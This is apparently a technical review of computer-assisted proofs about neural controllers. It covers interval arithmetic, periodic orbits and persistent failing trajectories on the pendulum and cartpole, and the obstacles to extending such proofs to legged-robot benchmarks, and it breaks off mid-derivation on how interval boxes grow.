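# Extending rigorous robustness analysis of neural controllers from the cartpole to higher-dimensional control benchmarks

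## What was proved about neural controllers on the pendulum and the cartpole

A neural controller, or policy, is a neural network that takes the measured state of a physical system and returns a control action, such as a torque on a joint or a push on a cart. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program simulates the system many thousands of times, scores each run with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the average score. They then judge whether the controller works by its average score over a hundred or so new runs. This is weak evidence about rare events, because a hundred runs can all miss a starting position from which the controller fails. Ordinary simulation also rounds every number, so a strange trajectory may be caused by rounding.

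Rigorous robustness analysis replaces sampling with mathematical proof. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) applied it to two standard test problems, the pendulum and the cartpole (a pole hinged to a cart on a track). They proved that controllers with high average scores can still produce trajectories that never settle at the target. In their computer-assisted proofs, a computer checks the inequalities the argument depends on and bounds every rounding error.

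The 2023 proofs cover the pendulum and the cartpole and leave higher-dimensional benchmarks to future work. Those benchmarks are usually simulated legged robots, and extending the proofs to them faces four obstacles: error bounds that widen at every simulation step and network layer, the size of the proofs, collisions between simulated bodies, and trajectories that are truly sensitive to where they start. How much each obstacle matters depends on exactly what the 2023 proofs establish and how.

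### The two systems

The pendulum is a rod with one end on a fixed pivot and a weak motor at the pivot. Two numbers fix its state: the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω. With the default constants (length 1, mass 1, gravity 10) the equation of motion is

dω/dt = 3u + 15 sin θ,

where u is the motor torque, limited to the range from −2 to 2. The motor contributes at most 6 and gravity as much as 15, so the motor can hold the rod against gravity only within about 24 degrees of upright. From further down, the controller has to swing the rod back and forth to gather speed. The simulator also clips ω to the range from −8 to 8. The reward at each step is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²), with θ measured the short way round, so the best possible score is 0. An episode lasts 200 steps of 0.05 seconds. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the Gymnasium library of test problems,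 keeps the same torque limit in its current version, where the controller receives three numbers: the cosine and sine of the angle, and the angular velocity.

The cartpole's state has four numbers: the cart's position x and velocity ẋ, and the pole's angle θ from upright and angular velocity θ̇. The controller outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by 10 to get the horizontal force F on the cart. No motor acts on the hinge, so the controller must swing the pole up and balance it by moving the cart. The reward is cos θ, which is 1 when the pole is upright and −1 when it hangs straight down. An episode lasts 500 steps of 0.01 seconds each, unless the cart goes more than 2.4 units from the centre, which ends it early.

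### The simulator as a map

Physics gives the accelerations of cart and pole as functions of the state and the force:

θ̈ = [6(M + m)g sin θ + 6(F − bẋ) cos θ − 3mℓθ̇² sin θ cos θ] / [4(M + m)ℓ − 3mℓ cos² θ]

ẍ = [3mg sin θ cos θ + 4(F − bẋ) − 2mℓθ̇² sin θ] / [4(M + m) − 3m cos² θ]

Here the cart's mass M and the pole's mass m are both 0.5, the pole's length ℓ is 0.6, gravity g is 9.82 and the friction coefficient b is 0.1. (In the appendix of the 2023 paper the sum m + ℓ stands where these formulas have the product mℓ. A mass plus a length has no physical meaning, so the sum is presumably a misprint.)

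A simulator advances this motion in steps of fixed length h. The simplest scheme, explicit Euler, moves every quantity along its present rate of change:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hẋₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + hθ̇ₖ

ẋₖ₊₁ = ẋₖ + hẍₖ

θ̇ₖ₊₁ = θ̇ₖ + hθ̈ₖ

Semi-implicit Euler first updates the two velocities as explicit Euler does, then uses the new velocities to update the positions: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + hẋₖ₊₁ and θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + hθ̇ₖ₊₁. For a pole at rest that leans 0.1 radians, with no force on the cart, the formulas give θ̈ ≈ 3.90 and ẍ ≈ 0.58. After one step of 0.01 seconds, both schemes give θ̇ ≈ 0.039, but the angle is still 0.1 under explicit Euler and about 0.10039 under semi-implicit Euler.

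Once the controller is fixed, the force is a function of the state, so the network and physics together form a single function from four numbers to four numbers, called the simulator map. All the theorems are about this map. A different scheme or step size gives a different map, even for the same physics. Reinforcement learning fits a controller to one particular map, including its flaws. *dm_control* (2020), which documents DeepMind's Control Suite of simulated bodies, warns that learning agents "are very good at discovering and exploiting instabilities" in a simulator. Cyranka and colleagues therefore had good reason to test each controller both on the map it was trained on and on maps with the other Euler scheme or a smaller step.

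### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and computes with these pairs so that the resulting interval always contains the true value. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Multiplying them means computing all four products of their ends and keeping the smallest and the largest. For [−1, 2] × [3, 5], the products are −3, −5, 6 and 10, so the result is [−5, 10]. The computer rounds lower ends down and upper ends up to account for rounding error. Sines, divisions and the activation functions of a neural network also have interval versions. When a formula is built from these operations, its interval version gives an interval containing every value the original formula could take.

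For example, suppose the cartpole's angle θ lies in [0.09, 0.11] and its angular velocity θ̇ lies in [−0.01, 0.01]. After an explicit Euler step of 0.01, the new angle is guaranteed to lie in [0.0899, 0.1101]. This interval is slightly wider than the first, and the widening compounds over an episode, partly because nearby trajectories separate and partly because interval boxes include states the system can't reach.

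To prove that a bad trajectory exists, Cyranka and colleagues run the simulator in interval arithmetic from a very thin box around the starting state and check at every step that the box stays away from the target. How many steps they can follow depends on the precision of the arithmetic. One pendulum trajectory of 1,000 steps needed at least 163 bits of precision, while ordinary double precision has 53.

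### Persistent solutions and periodic orbits

The study formally defines two kinds of trajectory that fail to settle. Let ŝ be the target state, N the number of steps in an episode and ε a positive tolerance. A persistent solution is a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_N with ‖ŝ − sⱼ‖ > ε for every j from 0 to N. A persistent periodic orbit is an infinite trajectory that repeats every n steps, for some n > 1, and stays more than ε from ŝ at every step. Angles that differ by whole turns count as equal, so a pendulum that keeps spinning in a regular pattern can be on a periodic orbit.

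Neither definition includes a measure of harm. With a small enough ε, a pole that trembles forever within a few degrees of upright qualifies, and so does one that never leaves the bottom. Each trajectory is therefore given a penalty, which also guides the search for bad trajectories. For the pendulum, the penalty is the negative of the reward. For the cartpole, it is −cos θ + ½θ̇² + ½ẋ² per step, which reaches its minimum of −1 when the pole is upright and the pole and cart are still. The velocity terms penalize motion, which the ordinary cartpole reward does not do because it depends only on the pole's angle.

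### A deep network, a small network and a formula

The study's own controllers all derive from a deep network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, trained with TD3, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. The connections between the two hidden layers alone have 120,000 weights. Engineers often prefer a controller they can read and check, so the researchers also made two kinds of simpler copy from the states stored during training. One is a small network, with 10 hidden units for the pendulum and 25 for the cartpole, fitted to reproduce the deep network's actions. The other is a symbolic controller, a short algebraic formula found by evolutionary search. The researchers then tuned the parameters of both copies to raise the average return.

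For the pendulum they added a formula from earlier work by Landajuela and colleagues:

u = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

The most complex of their cartpole formulas, with a complexity of 21 (roughly, the number of operations in it), is, with s for sin θ and rounded coefficients,

F/10 = (6.76s + 3.62θ̇) / [−0.75(3.25s + 0.66θ̇)(9.13s + 1.20θ̇) − 0.14],

clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The cart's position and velocity do not occur in it, nor in the two simpler cartpole formulas. Such a controller can balance the pole, but it has no means of telling whether the cart is at the centre of the track or a long way past the end.

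### Pendulum orbits

The pendulum proofs concern symbolic controllers. The appendix has about 120 entries for proven periodic orbits, many of them mirror images. Ten belong to the Landajuela formula, and in each the rod repeats one full counter-clockwise turn forever. The shortest takes 28 steps (explicit Euler, h = 0.05) and the longest 1,870 (semi-implicit Euler, h = 0.001). Their turns take similar amounts of simulated time, 1.4 and 1.87 seconds, and the large step count comes from the small step size. Every step lowers the return by at least 0.198, so the return falls without limit as the episode grows longer.

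None of those ten orbits occurs under semi-implicit Euler with h = 0.05, the map the formula was meant for. The authors simulated 100 starting angles under that map, and all of them settled upright. Their theorem labels the explicit scheme at h = 0.05 "native", but only its step size matches that map. The authors derived another formula, of complexity 9, themselves and tuned it by gradient descent. For this formula they proved orbits of 35 to 38 steps under the training map itself, as well as at smaller step sizes and under the other scheme, so a change of simulator cannot explain all of its orbits.

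A computer-checked theorem guarantees that a true orbit exists within a tiny distance of each numerical one. The paper also describes the orbits as stable, meaning that trajectories that start nearby stay nearby. Stability is not part of the theorem, but is inferred from the fact that the orbits were found by searching through forward simulations.

The proven persistent solutions for the pendulum are more mixed. Under one formula of complexity 7, the rod starts about 24 degrees from hanging, fails to swing up within 1,000 steps and collects a return of about −7,483. Many other solutions reach the target late. One trajectory, under a formula of complexity 13, arrives after 162 steps with a return of about −460. Many of these late trajectories start within a thousandth of a radian of hanging at rest. Several of the formulas give zero torque at exactly that state, so the rod barely moves until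 a tiny deviation grows. Arriving late from such a start is a defect, but a narrower one than spinning endlessly.

For the deep network on the pendulum, the search found no stable periodic orbit and no especially long persistent solution. The worst return it found at the training settings was about −426 over 1,000 steps, but the paper does not prove this result.

### Cartpole trajectories under the simpler controllers

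For the symbolic formulas and the small network, Cyranka and colleagues proved that there are persistent solutions lasting 2,000 steps. This is 20 seconds of simulated time at the training step of 0.01 seconds, and four times the length of a training episode. The cart leaves the track in every case they tabulate. They switched off the rule that would have ended the episode when this happened, so the accumulated penalties include steps after the cart has left the track.

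For the complexity-21 formula at the training step size, the appendix lists penalties of up to 26,674 under explicit Euler and up to 37,943 under semi-implicit Euler. Over a run of 2,000 steps, the first figure corresponds to an average combined speed of cart and pole of about 5 (in metres and radians per second). Penalties this large can occur even while the pole stays nearly upright. In the semi-implicit case, the pole settled about 0.01 radians from upright while the cart drifted away ever faster, which the ordinary reward would count as nearly perfect until the cart crossed the boundary.

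The small network is more erratic. Under explicit Euler, which it was trained with, the largest proven penalty at a step of 0.01 is 519. Under semi-implicit Euler, one trajectory reaches a penalty of 2.68 million, which implies an average speed of about 50, while the other four in the same group total between −6.3 and 0.8. A pole balanced at rest throughout would total −2,000, so those four runs are also poor, though far less extreme.

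### Cartpole orbits and unproved failures of the deep network

The deep network has four proven periodic orbits on the cartpole. To the authors' knowledge, these were the first proofs of a periodic orbit for a deep neural controller.

| Scheme | Step size as printed | Steps per period | Period in seconds (steps × step size) | Largest tilt (radians) | Mean penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
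| Explicit Euler | 0.009808 | 74 | 0.73 | 0.061 | −0.8918 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.009821 | 69 | 0.68 | 0.052 | −0.9136 |
| Explicit Euler | 0.0004972 | 141 | 0.070 | 0.058 | −0.8985 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.0004909 | 138 | 0.068 | 0.053 | −0.9098 |

The last two step sizes seem to be missing a factor of ten. The theorem places these orbits at steps within 2% of 0.005, which fits 0.004972 and 0.004909. With this correction, their periods become 0.70 and 0.68 seconds, in line with the other two orbits, and all four would be the same small oscillation computed at two resolutions. None of the four has a step of exactly 0.01, the training step, because the step size was treated as an unknown to make the proofs work. The closest orbits have steps just under 2% smaller.

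These orbits are mild failures that an engineer might well accept in a working machine. The pole never leans more than about 0.06 radians, or 3.5 degrees, and the mean penalty is close to the ideal value of −1. The tilt accounts for less than 0.002 of the shortfall, and small velocities account for the rest. The orbits count as persistent because the largest of |ẋ|, |θ| and |θ̇| exceeds a tolerance of about 0.036 at every step. This distance excludes the cart's position.

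A numerical search found far worse trajectories. With the step halved to 0.005, it found a 2,000-step run of the deep network with an accumulated penalty of about 396,000 under semi-implicit Euler, and another with about 1,180 under explicit Euler. (The table lists these values under a heading for summed rewards, but a sum of 2,000 cosines cannot fall below −2,000, so they must be penalties with the sign reversed.) At the training step of 0.01, the worst runs found had totals of −227 and −307, far from both a balanced pole and a runaway. The known severe failures of the deep network therefore occur on a map it was not trained on.

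None of these runs has a proof. The authors report in Remark 6 that they could not rigorously compute the penalties. They attribute this to the wrapping effect, in which interval boxes grow as the computer feeds each box into the next step, and say it is "made much worse by the width of the network (400,300)" and by the length of the episode. The proof for the periodic orbits avoids this problem because it encloses all the states of an orbit at once instead of pushing one box through thousands of steps.

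Even with four state variables, the strongest proofs cover the simplest controllers. For the controller of most practical interest, only harmless behaviour has been proved, and the harmful behaviour still lacks a proof.

### Discrepancies in the published figures

*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* appeared in the proceedings of ECAI 2023 (the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence). The conference version has the same theorems as the preprint and refers to the preprint for the appendix. Several numbers in the text common to both versions do not match the appendix.

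Theorem 5, on the cartpole, gives penalties of at least 2.66 × 10⁵ and 3.77 × 10⁵ for the complexity-21 formula. The appendix entries with the same leading digits are ten times smaller, at 26,674 and 37,746. The smaller values are also supported by the caption to a plot of one such trajectory, which gives 37,746, and by the numerical search, which found 29,878 and 41,447 for the same two settings.

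In the same theorem, the small network's penalty under explicit Euler is 6,263, apparently at the training step of 0.01. The appendix lists 6,263 at a step of 0.0025. The largest value it lists at 0.01 is 519, which agrees with the 521 from the search.

Another pair of figures differs by a factor of ten. For the small network under semi-implicit Euler at a step of 0.005, the penalty is about 798,000 in the main text and 7.98 million in the appendix, and nothing indicates which is right.

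Cyranka and colleagues also word one of their conclusions inconsistently. Their introduction calls robustness "inversely proportional to the number of parameters", but they later call it proportional to parametric complexity and treat this as the same conjecture. Their data fit the later wording, since the deep network did best and the formulas worst. However, three kinds of controller on two systems are weak evidence for strict proportionality.

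None of this affects whether the trajectories exist, but it does change their size. The appendix values for the complexity-21 formula and the small network's explicit runs are the better basis for comparing a new method with the 2023 results.

### The larger benchmarks

State dimension, the number of real numbers needed to specify a system's state, is the natural first measure of how much harder the higher-dimensional benchmarks are. *dm_control* lists the dimensions of every body in the Control Suite. The suite's hopper is a one-legged robot and its walker and cheetah are two-legged robots, all confined to a vertical plane. Its humanoid has 21 joints and moves in three dimensions. All four push against the ground, so their simulators must handle contact. The suite also has carts with two or three poles in series, which raise the dimension without adding legs or a floor. It simulates most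 of its bodies with semi-implicit Euler, one of the two integration schemes in the 2023 proofs.

The same name can refer to different systems in different libraries. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that runs many simulations in parallel, the Gymnasium hopper has 3 actions, and its controller receives 5 positions and 6 velocities. The observations omit one further position, so the state has 12 numbers, compared with 14 in the Control Suite. The number of observations can be an even more misleading measure of state dimension. In the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* environment, the controller receives 348 numbers and returns 17, but many of the 348 are quantities derived from the state.

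A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is a common test case in the verification literature. Modelled as a single rigid body, it has 12 state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity, and four inputs, one per rotor. The table uses these counts for the quadrotor and the Control Suite's for the other rows.

| System | State dimension | Action dimension | Numbers observed by the controller |
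|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Cart with two poles | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Cart with three poles | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Quadrotor (rigid body) | 12 | 4 | depends on the sensors |
| Hopper | 14 | 4 | 15 |
| Walker | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Cheetah | 18 | 6 | 17 |
| Humanoid | 54 | 21 | 67 |

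## Finding and defining bad trajectories in more dimensions

A computer-assisted proof can confirm that a bad trajectory exists only after someone has found a candidate. Cyranka and colleagues find candidates by optimisation, which is far easier with the cartpole's four state variables than with a humanoid's 54. Legged robots add a second difficulty because the 2023 definition of a bad trajectory depends on a target state, which a walking robot doesn't have.

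### The search algorithm

The researchers first fix a controller, an integration scheme, a step size and a box of allowed starting states. They then use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an evolutionary optimiser, to search the box for the starting state with the largest total penalty over an episode. In each round, CMA-ES draws a handful of starting states from a bell-shaped distribution, simulates a full episode from each and ranks them by penalty. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the worst starts and stretches it along the directions in which they lie. CMA-ES needs no derivatives, which suits a simulator with clipped torques and velocities.

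The researchers repeat this search several times for each setting and sort the results by penalty. To set the threshold for a bad penalty, they suggest simulating some random starts and using the largest penalty among them.

The program then searches each candidate for a periodic orbit. It takes a stretch of the trajectory that nearly closes on itself and applies Newton's method, which adjusts all the states together until each one leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. If this works, the prover tries to show that a true orbit exists nearby. If Newton's method finds no orbit, the program tries to prove that the candidate is a persistent solution.

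Whether a trajectory counts as persistent depends on the length of the episode. One plotted pendulum trajectory follows an unstable periodic orbit for a while and nearly settles upright after 17.8 seconds. But its 1,000-step episode lasts 12.5 seconds, so the trajectory counts as persistent, with a return of about −7,527.

The results also depend on the box of starting states. All the cartpole starts in the appendix lie within about 0.5 of the state with the pole hanging at rest and the cart at the centre. For the small network under explicit Euler, the worst starts are at the edge of that range, with a pole angle about 0.5 radians from hanging and velocities close to 0.5, so a larger box might well contain worse ones.

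Engineers call this kind of search falsification. They look for a run that violates a requirement instead of trying to prove that the system meets it. They often write the requirement as a formula about the whole run, and a program calculates the margin by which a run satisfies it. If a robot's torso must always stay above 0.8 metres, for example, the margin is the lowest height in the run minus 0.8. If the robot falls near the end of an episode and its torso dips to 0.7 metres, the margin is −0.1, even though the total reward could still be high.

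In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues search in two layers. The inner layer looks for a violating run in one version of the simulator. The outer layer looks for the smallest change to the simulator's parameters that makes a violation possible, because small deviations are the most likely in practice. In their example, a simulated car must stay between two boundaries, and the parameters scale its steering and speed commands. Instead of using an outer layer, Cyranka and colleagues test a short list of schemes and step sizes.

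### From four starting numbers to 54

CMA-ES estimates how each pair of variables should vary together. For n variables, this takes n(n + 1)/2 numbers, which is 10 for the cartpole and 1,485 for the humanoid. With its standard settings, the optimiser draws 4 + 3 ln n starting states per round (rounded down), or 8 for the cartpole and 15 for the humanoid. It therefore needs two rounds on the cartpole and 99 on the humanoid to collect at least as many scores as there are numbers to estimate, and each score requires simulating a full episode.

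Bad starting states can also become much rarer. Suppose they fill a region half as wide as the search box in every direction. With four variables, that region takes up one sixteenth of the box, so random sampling finds it quickly. With 54 variables, it takes up about one part in 18 quadrillion.

This calculation is pessimistic, because some variables may not matter. The cartpole formulas ignore the cart, and the appendix lists five starts for one of them with different cart positions and the same penalty, 8,768.342. That search therefore had three variables that mattered. On flat ground, a humanoid's horizontal position and heading usually make no difference either, which leaves 51 variables. But these must be physically consistent with one another. A box around a standing pose contains many states in which a foot is below the floor, and the search has to discard or repair them. A chaotic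 controller would make the search harder still, because neighbouring starts could have very different penalties.

One way to reduce the work is to vary only two state variables at a time. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (2025) does this for control problems with more than two state variables, holding the others at fixed values such as zero velocity. A 54-variable system has 1,431 of these two-variable slices through any one state. If a bad trajectory starts from a point that differs from that state in three or more variables, none of the slices contains that starting point.

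A search that finds no bad trajectories doesn't prove that none exist. The deep pendulum network, for example, may have a stable periodic orbit that the 2023 search missed. Random testing can at least bound the probability of failure. In *ControlHarbor* (2026), Wei, Ali and colleagues grade controllers for legged robots and other systems on random runs. If all n runs succeed, the probability of failure is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This bound is 45% for five runs, 7.2% for 40 and 3.0% for 100. The formula doesn't apply to CMA-ES, because each round of starting states depends on the results of the previous round.

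### What counts as failure for a walking robot

For a walking robot, the nearest equivalent of an upright pole at rest is standing still. With this as the target, the definition of a persistent solution misclassifies both good and bad behaviour. Walking steadily at one metre per second counts as a persistent solution because the robot never comes to rest, while a robot that ignores the command to walk and stands still counts as having reached the target.

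Periodic orbits have the same problem. Steady walking is nearly periodic, and an ideal gait is a persistent periodic orbit if states that differ only in forward position count as equal, as pendulum angles that differ by whole turns do. Roboticists treat this as success. *Robust Feedback Motion Policy Design Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) plots the joint movements of Digit, a two-legged robot, and presents their convergence to a closed loop as evidence of stable walking. After a sideways push, the joints returned to the loop.

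Distance from a reference gait is therefore a natural replacement for distance from a point. If Γ is the set of states in the desired gait, the distance from a state s to the gait is the smallest value of ‖s − p‖ over all p in Γ. In *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to follow a periodic gait calculated in advance. The robot started from standing and converged to the gait, and they also measured the error once per step, when a foot hit the ground. However, their stability theorems concern convergence to a point, and the paper leaves convergence to a gait, with its foot impacts, to future work.

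This definition needs a reference gait, but the usual hopper, walker and humanoid benchmarks reward forward motion without prescribing one. The trained controller's own gait could serve as the reference, but then another equally good gait would count as a failure. The distance also ignores timing, so if it left out velocities, a robot frozen in mid-stride could have a small error.

A return threshold works with any benchmark that has a reward, but it can miss obvious failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares nine learned simulators of a four-legged robot by training two policies in each and testing them in a physics simulator. The policies from the two most damaged simulators stood still and followed no command, but their returns ranked third and fourth of the nine.

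Those policies also never fell, so counting falls would have missed them. Definitions of a fall vary. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a robot succeeds if it crosses the terrain without its base touching anything. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) uses base height to judge both whether a robot has fallen and whether it has recovered. Under a height limit, a deep crouch can count as a fall.

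A stricter definition could require the fallen state to recur, so that the robot stays down or keeps falling. This comes closest to the 2023 idea of persistence. But it wouldn't count a trajectory as bad if the robot falls hard once and gets up, and it doesn't work when the simulator ends the episode at the first fall.

Wei and colleagues combine several tests in an ordered list. The first requires their humanoid to stay up, and the next three also require it to travel at least 3, 8 and 15 metres respectively. The list detects both falling and standing still. A rigorous version could use interval bounds to prove that a robot travels less than 3 metres in an episode, but this wouldn't show whether the robot would have started walking a second later.

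### Are simpler controllers less robust?

Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers are less robust. They call a controller robust if it keeps its average return when the integration scheme or step size changes, and if no region of starting states leads to extremely poor returns. To test the first condition, they ran each cartpole controller for 100 episodes under four simulator maps. The table shows mean returns ± standard deviations.

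| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 (training map) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 | Explicit, 0.005 | Semi-implicit, 0.005 | Explicit/semi-implicit discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, complexity 21 | 334.3 ± 37 | 220.2 ± 96.7 | 632.2 ± 119.3 | 474.6 ± 194.3 | 121.9 ± 88.9 |
| Small network, 25 units | 332.9 ± 79.2 | 273.3 ± 128.7 | 683.7 ± 103.3 | 585.1 ± 229.1 | 86.6 ± 135.1 |
| Deep network | 382.9 ± 9 | 381.2 ± 9.1 | 764.0 ± 18.1 | 760.9 ± 18.4 | 1.7 ± 0.9 |

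The discrepancy, which is the average absolute difference between the two schemes' returns from the same starting state, is about 70 times larger for the formula than for the deep network. Returns roughly double at the smaller step because an episode of the same duration has twice as many steps. Allowing for this, halving the step under explicit Euler makes little difference to any of the controllers, and the change of scheme causes most of the loss in performance.

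The pendulum results count against better training as the explanation for the deep network's advantage, even though the network was also the best of the three on the training map. On the training map, the formula from Landajuela and colleagues had a mean return of −150 and the deep network had −149. Under explicit Euler with the same step, the formula fell to −703 while the deep network scored −138.

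Other measurements fit the claim less well. On the cartpole's training map, the simpler, small network did slightly better than the deep one, with a mean penalty of 404 compared with 426. Under semi-implicit Euler, the small network's mean penalty rose to 1,413, with a standard deviation of 9,670. A single runaway trajectory with a penalty of about 97,000 among a hundred ordinary runs would produce similar figures, so the average may reflect one rare event.

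Comparing controllers by their worst cases can even reverse their order. Under semi-implicit Euler with a step of 0.005, the deep network's runaway had a penalty of about 396,000, while the worst penalty the search found for the formula was about 11,200. The deep network's mean return and small spread on that map gave no indication of such a run. A controller can therefore do well on the first part of the definition of robustness and badly on the second.

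The sample is also small, with one TD3 network per system and simpler controllers mostly copied from those two networks. A new training run could give a different result. For example, in *PhySA* (2026), which concerns smoother humanoid movement, a single sample showed a 59.5% reduction in joint acceleration, but three replications showed only 7.2%, which was not statistically significant.

The controllers differ in more than simplicity. The cartpole formulas ignore the cart, so they lack information that the deep network has. A linear formula with all four state variables would be simpler still and would include that information. The formulas may also be fragile because the researchers tuned them so closely to one map. Before tuning, a pendulum formula copied from the deep network had a mean return of −1,061. After tuning on the training map, the two complexity-9 formulas reached −207 and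 −165. Tuning a formula on several maps at once would help to separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

Even the number of parameters is an ambiguous measure. *RANDPOL* (2025) trained only the final layer of a network that controlled a four-legged robot, and left the hidden layers at their random initial weights. Such a controller has few trained parameters but still computes a complicated function.

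### Tests on legged robots

Researchers often train walking policies in Nvidia's Isaac simulators, which run thousands of robots in parallel, and then test them in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind the Control Suite. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common check before using a real robot. Switching simulators changes the contact model as well as the numerical method, so it is a broader change than the one in the 2023 study. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists integrator type and step size among the causes of differences between simulated and real robots.

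Many policies still work when moved to a different physics engine. *UniLab* (2026) transferred trained policies between two engines in both directions and ran 100 episodes for each combination. The locomotion policies succeeded in every episode. *SKooP* (2026) reports no failures in its main comparison of a four-legged robot in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo, although the robot followed turning commands less accurately in MuJoCo. That comparison used a small positive rotor inertia in MuJoCo. The policy failed in MuJoCo when the rotor inertia was zero, as it was in training.

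A change of time step can matter too. *Around the World* (2026), which describes a 270-gram four-legged robot whose lower legs weigh only about a gram each, reports a severe failure in Isaac Gym at a step of 2 milliseconds. The simulator held each motor torque constant over several internal iterations, which affected ground contact differently from MuJoCo's single steps of 1 millisecond. The team found the problem by replaying the same run in different engines, and switched from torque to position commands for training in Isaac Gym.

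Contact settings can also make a policy look better than it is. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) reports that a robot's feet slid in MuJoCo while it stood still. Raising one contact-solver setting from 1 to 100 almost stopped the sliding, but the paper attributes this to unrealistic grip rather than a robust policy.

These experiments show that learned walking policies can be sensitive to the simulator, but they don't compare deep networks with formulas or linear controllers. *Walk the PLANC* (2026) compares versions of a humanoid policy and finds that removing parts of the training method makes the gait less regular in a second simulator, which is evidence about training rather than the size of the controller.

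*ControlHarbor* makes a more direct comparison, though it changes the robot's physics, not the integrator. Wei and colleagues asked AI coding agents to write non-neural controllers for the MuJoCo hopper, walker and humanoid, then compared them with deep policies under changes such as 20% weaker motors, 30% less friction and a heavier torso.

The best simple controllers for speed on the hopper and walker were linear formulas with a clock to time the gait and coefficients set by an automatic search. On the unmodified walker, one had a return of 5,265, against 4,701 for a deep TD3 policy. Under the physical changes, the linear controllers fell in almost every test. This partly agrees with the 2023 claim, but the deep policies were fragile too. The TD3 hopper never stayed up under two of the four changes, and the TD3 walker fell when its motors were weaker.

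Other simple controllers were much more robust. SIMBICON, a hand-designed method that cycles through a few target poses and corrects the robot's balance at each step, survived all four changes on the walker with 69% of the TD3 return. On the humanoid, a SIMBICON controller matched the return of a deep policy trained with SAC, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and succeeded in more than 94% of runs under every change. The agents had written this controller for a task whose goals included both robustness and speed.

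Wei and colleagues also trained deep policies on simulators whose physics varied from one episode to the next. The walker policy trained this way passed the test that the ordinary TD3 policy had failed, but the hopper policy still failed its test. On the humanoid, a policy trained with varied physics, pushes, noise and delay withstood 100-newton pushes in 95% of runs. None of the nine controllers the agents wrote for the humanoid passed that test.

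In these tests, robustness depended more on the controller's design and the conditions its designers had prepared it for than on its number of parameters. However, each deep policy came from a single training run, and none of the tests repeated the change of integrator that the 2023 claim was based on.

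## Wrapping error and true sensitivity along a trajectory

Once an interval box grows wide enough to include the target, it no longer proves that a trajectory stays away from the target. Cyranka and colleagues could not bound the deep cartpole network's penalties for this reason. The widening has four separate sources, and a remedy for one may not reduce another, but they call all of it the wrapping effect.

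### Four sources of width

Rounding error arises because a computer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. With p bits, an operation can be off by about one part in 2ᵖ, so interval arithmetic widens the result by that much. In double precision, which has 53 bits, this is about one part in 10¹⁶.

Dependency error occurs when a variable appears more than once in a formula, because interval arithmetic lets each occurrence take a different value. If v lies in [−1, 1], then v − 0.1v equals 0.9v and lies in [−0.9, 0.9], but subtracting the intervals gives [−1.1, 1.1]. Friction and damping have this form, so a quantity that shrinks can appear to grow. The product sin θ cos θ in the cartpole equations has the same problem. For θ between 0.7 and 0.9, the product lies between 0.487 and 0.5, but multiplying the intervals for sine and cosine gives [0.400, 0.599], which is about 15 times too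 wide. Rewriting the product as ½ sin 2θ removes the error.

Wrapping error arises when the simulator map turns a box of states into a tilted or curved shape and interval arithmetic encloses that shape in a new upright box, which includes states the system can't reach. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) illustrates this with a classical example by Ramon Moore, a square with sides of 0.1 that rotates rigidly about the origin. Rotating the square by an angle φ and enclosing it in an upright box multiplies its width by |cos φ| + |sin φ|, which is √2 for 45 degrees. After eight such rotations, each time enclosing the result in a new box, the box is 1.6 wide, 16 times the width of the true square, which is back where it started.

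The remaining source is true divergence, where the trajectories inside the box move apart. If a pendulum stands almost upright and its motor is off, a small difference in starting angle grows by a factor of about 48 per second. Any correct box has to grow with it, because the divergence is a property of the system. Only dependency and wrapping therefore cause overestimation, and *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations* (2015) also describes them as its two causes.

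### How a box grows from step to step

The difference between wrapping and true divergence comes down to plus and minus signs. Let J be the Jacobian of the simulator map, the table of numbers in which the entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in the new value of variable i per unit change in the old value of variable j. If two trajectories differ by a tiny amount δₖ at step k, then at the next step they differ by

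δₖ₊₁ = Jₖ δₖ.

Now take a small box that extends a distance rⱼ either side of its centre in each variable j. A state in the box deviates from the centre by some δⱼ between −rⱼ and rⱼ, and the new value of variable i deviates by the sum of the terms Jᵢⱼδⱼ. This sum is largest when every δⱼ is at the end of its range that makes its term positive, which gives the sum of |Jᵢⱼ|rⱼ. The radii of the new box are therefore

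rₖ₊₁ = |Jₖ| rₖ,

where |J| is the Jacobian with every minus sign removed. After N steps,

δ_N = J_N₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀ δ₀, but r_N = |J_N₋₁| ⋯ |J₁||J₀| r₀.

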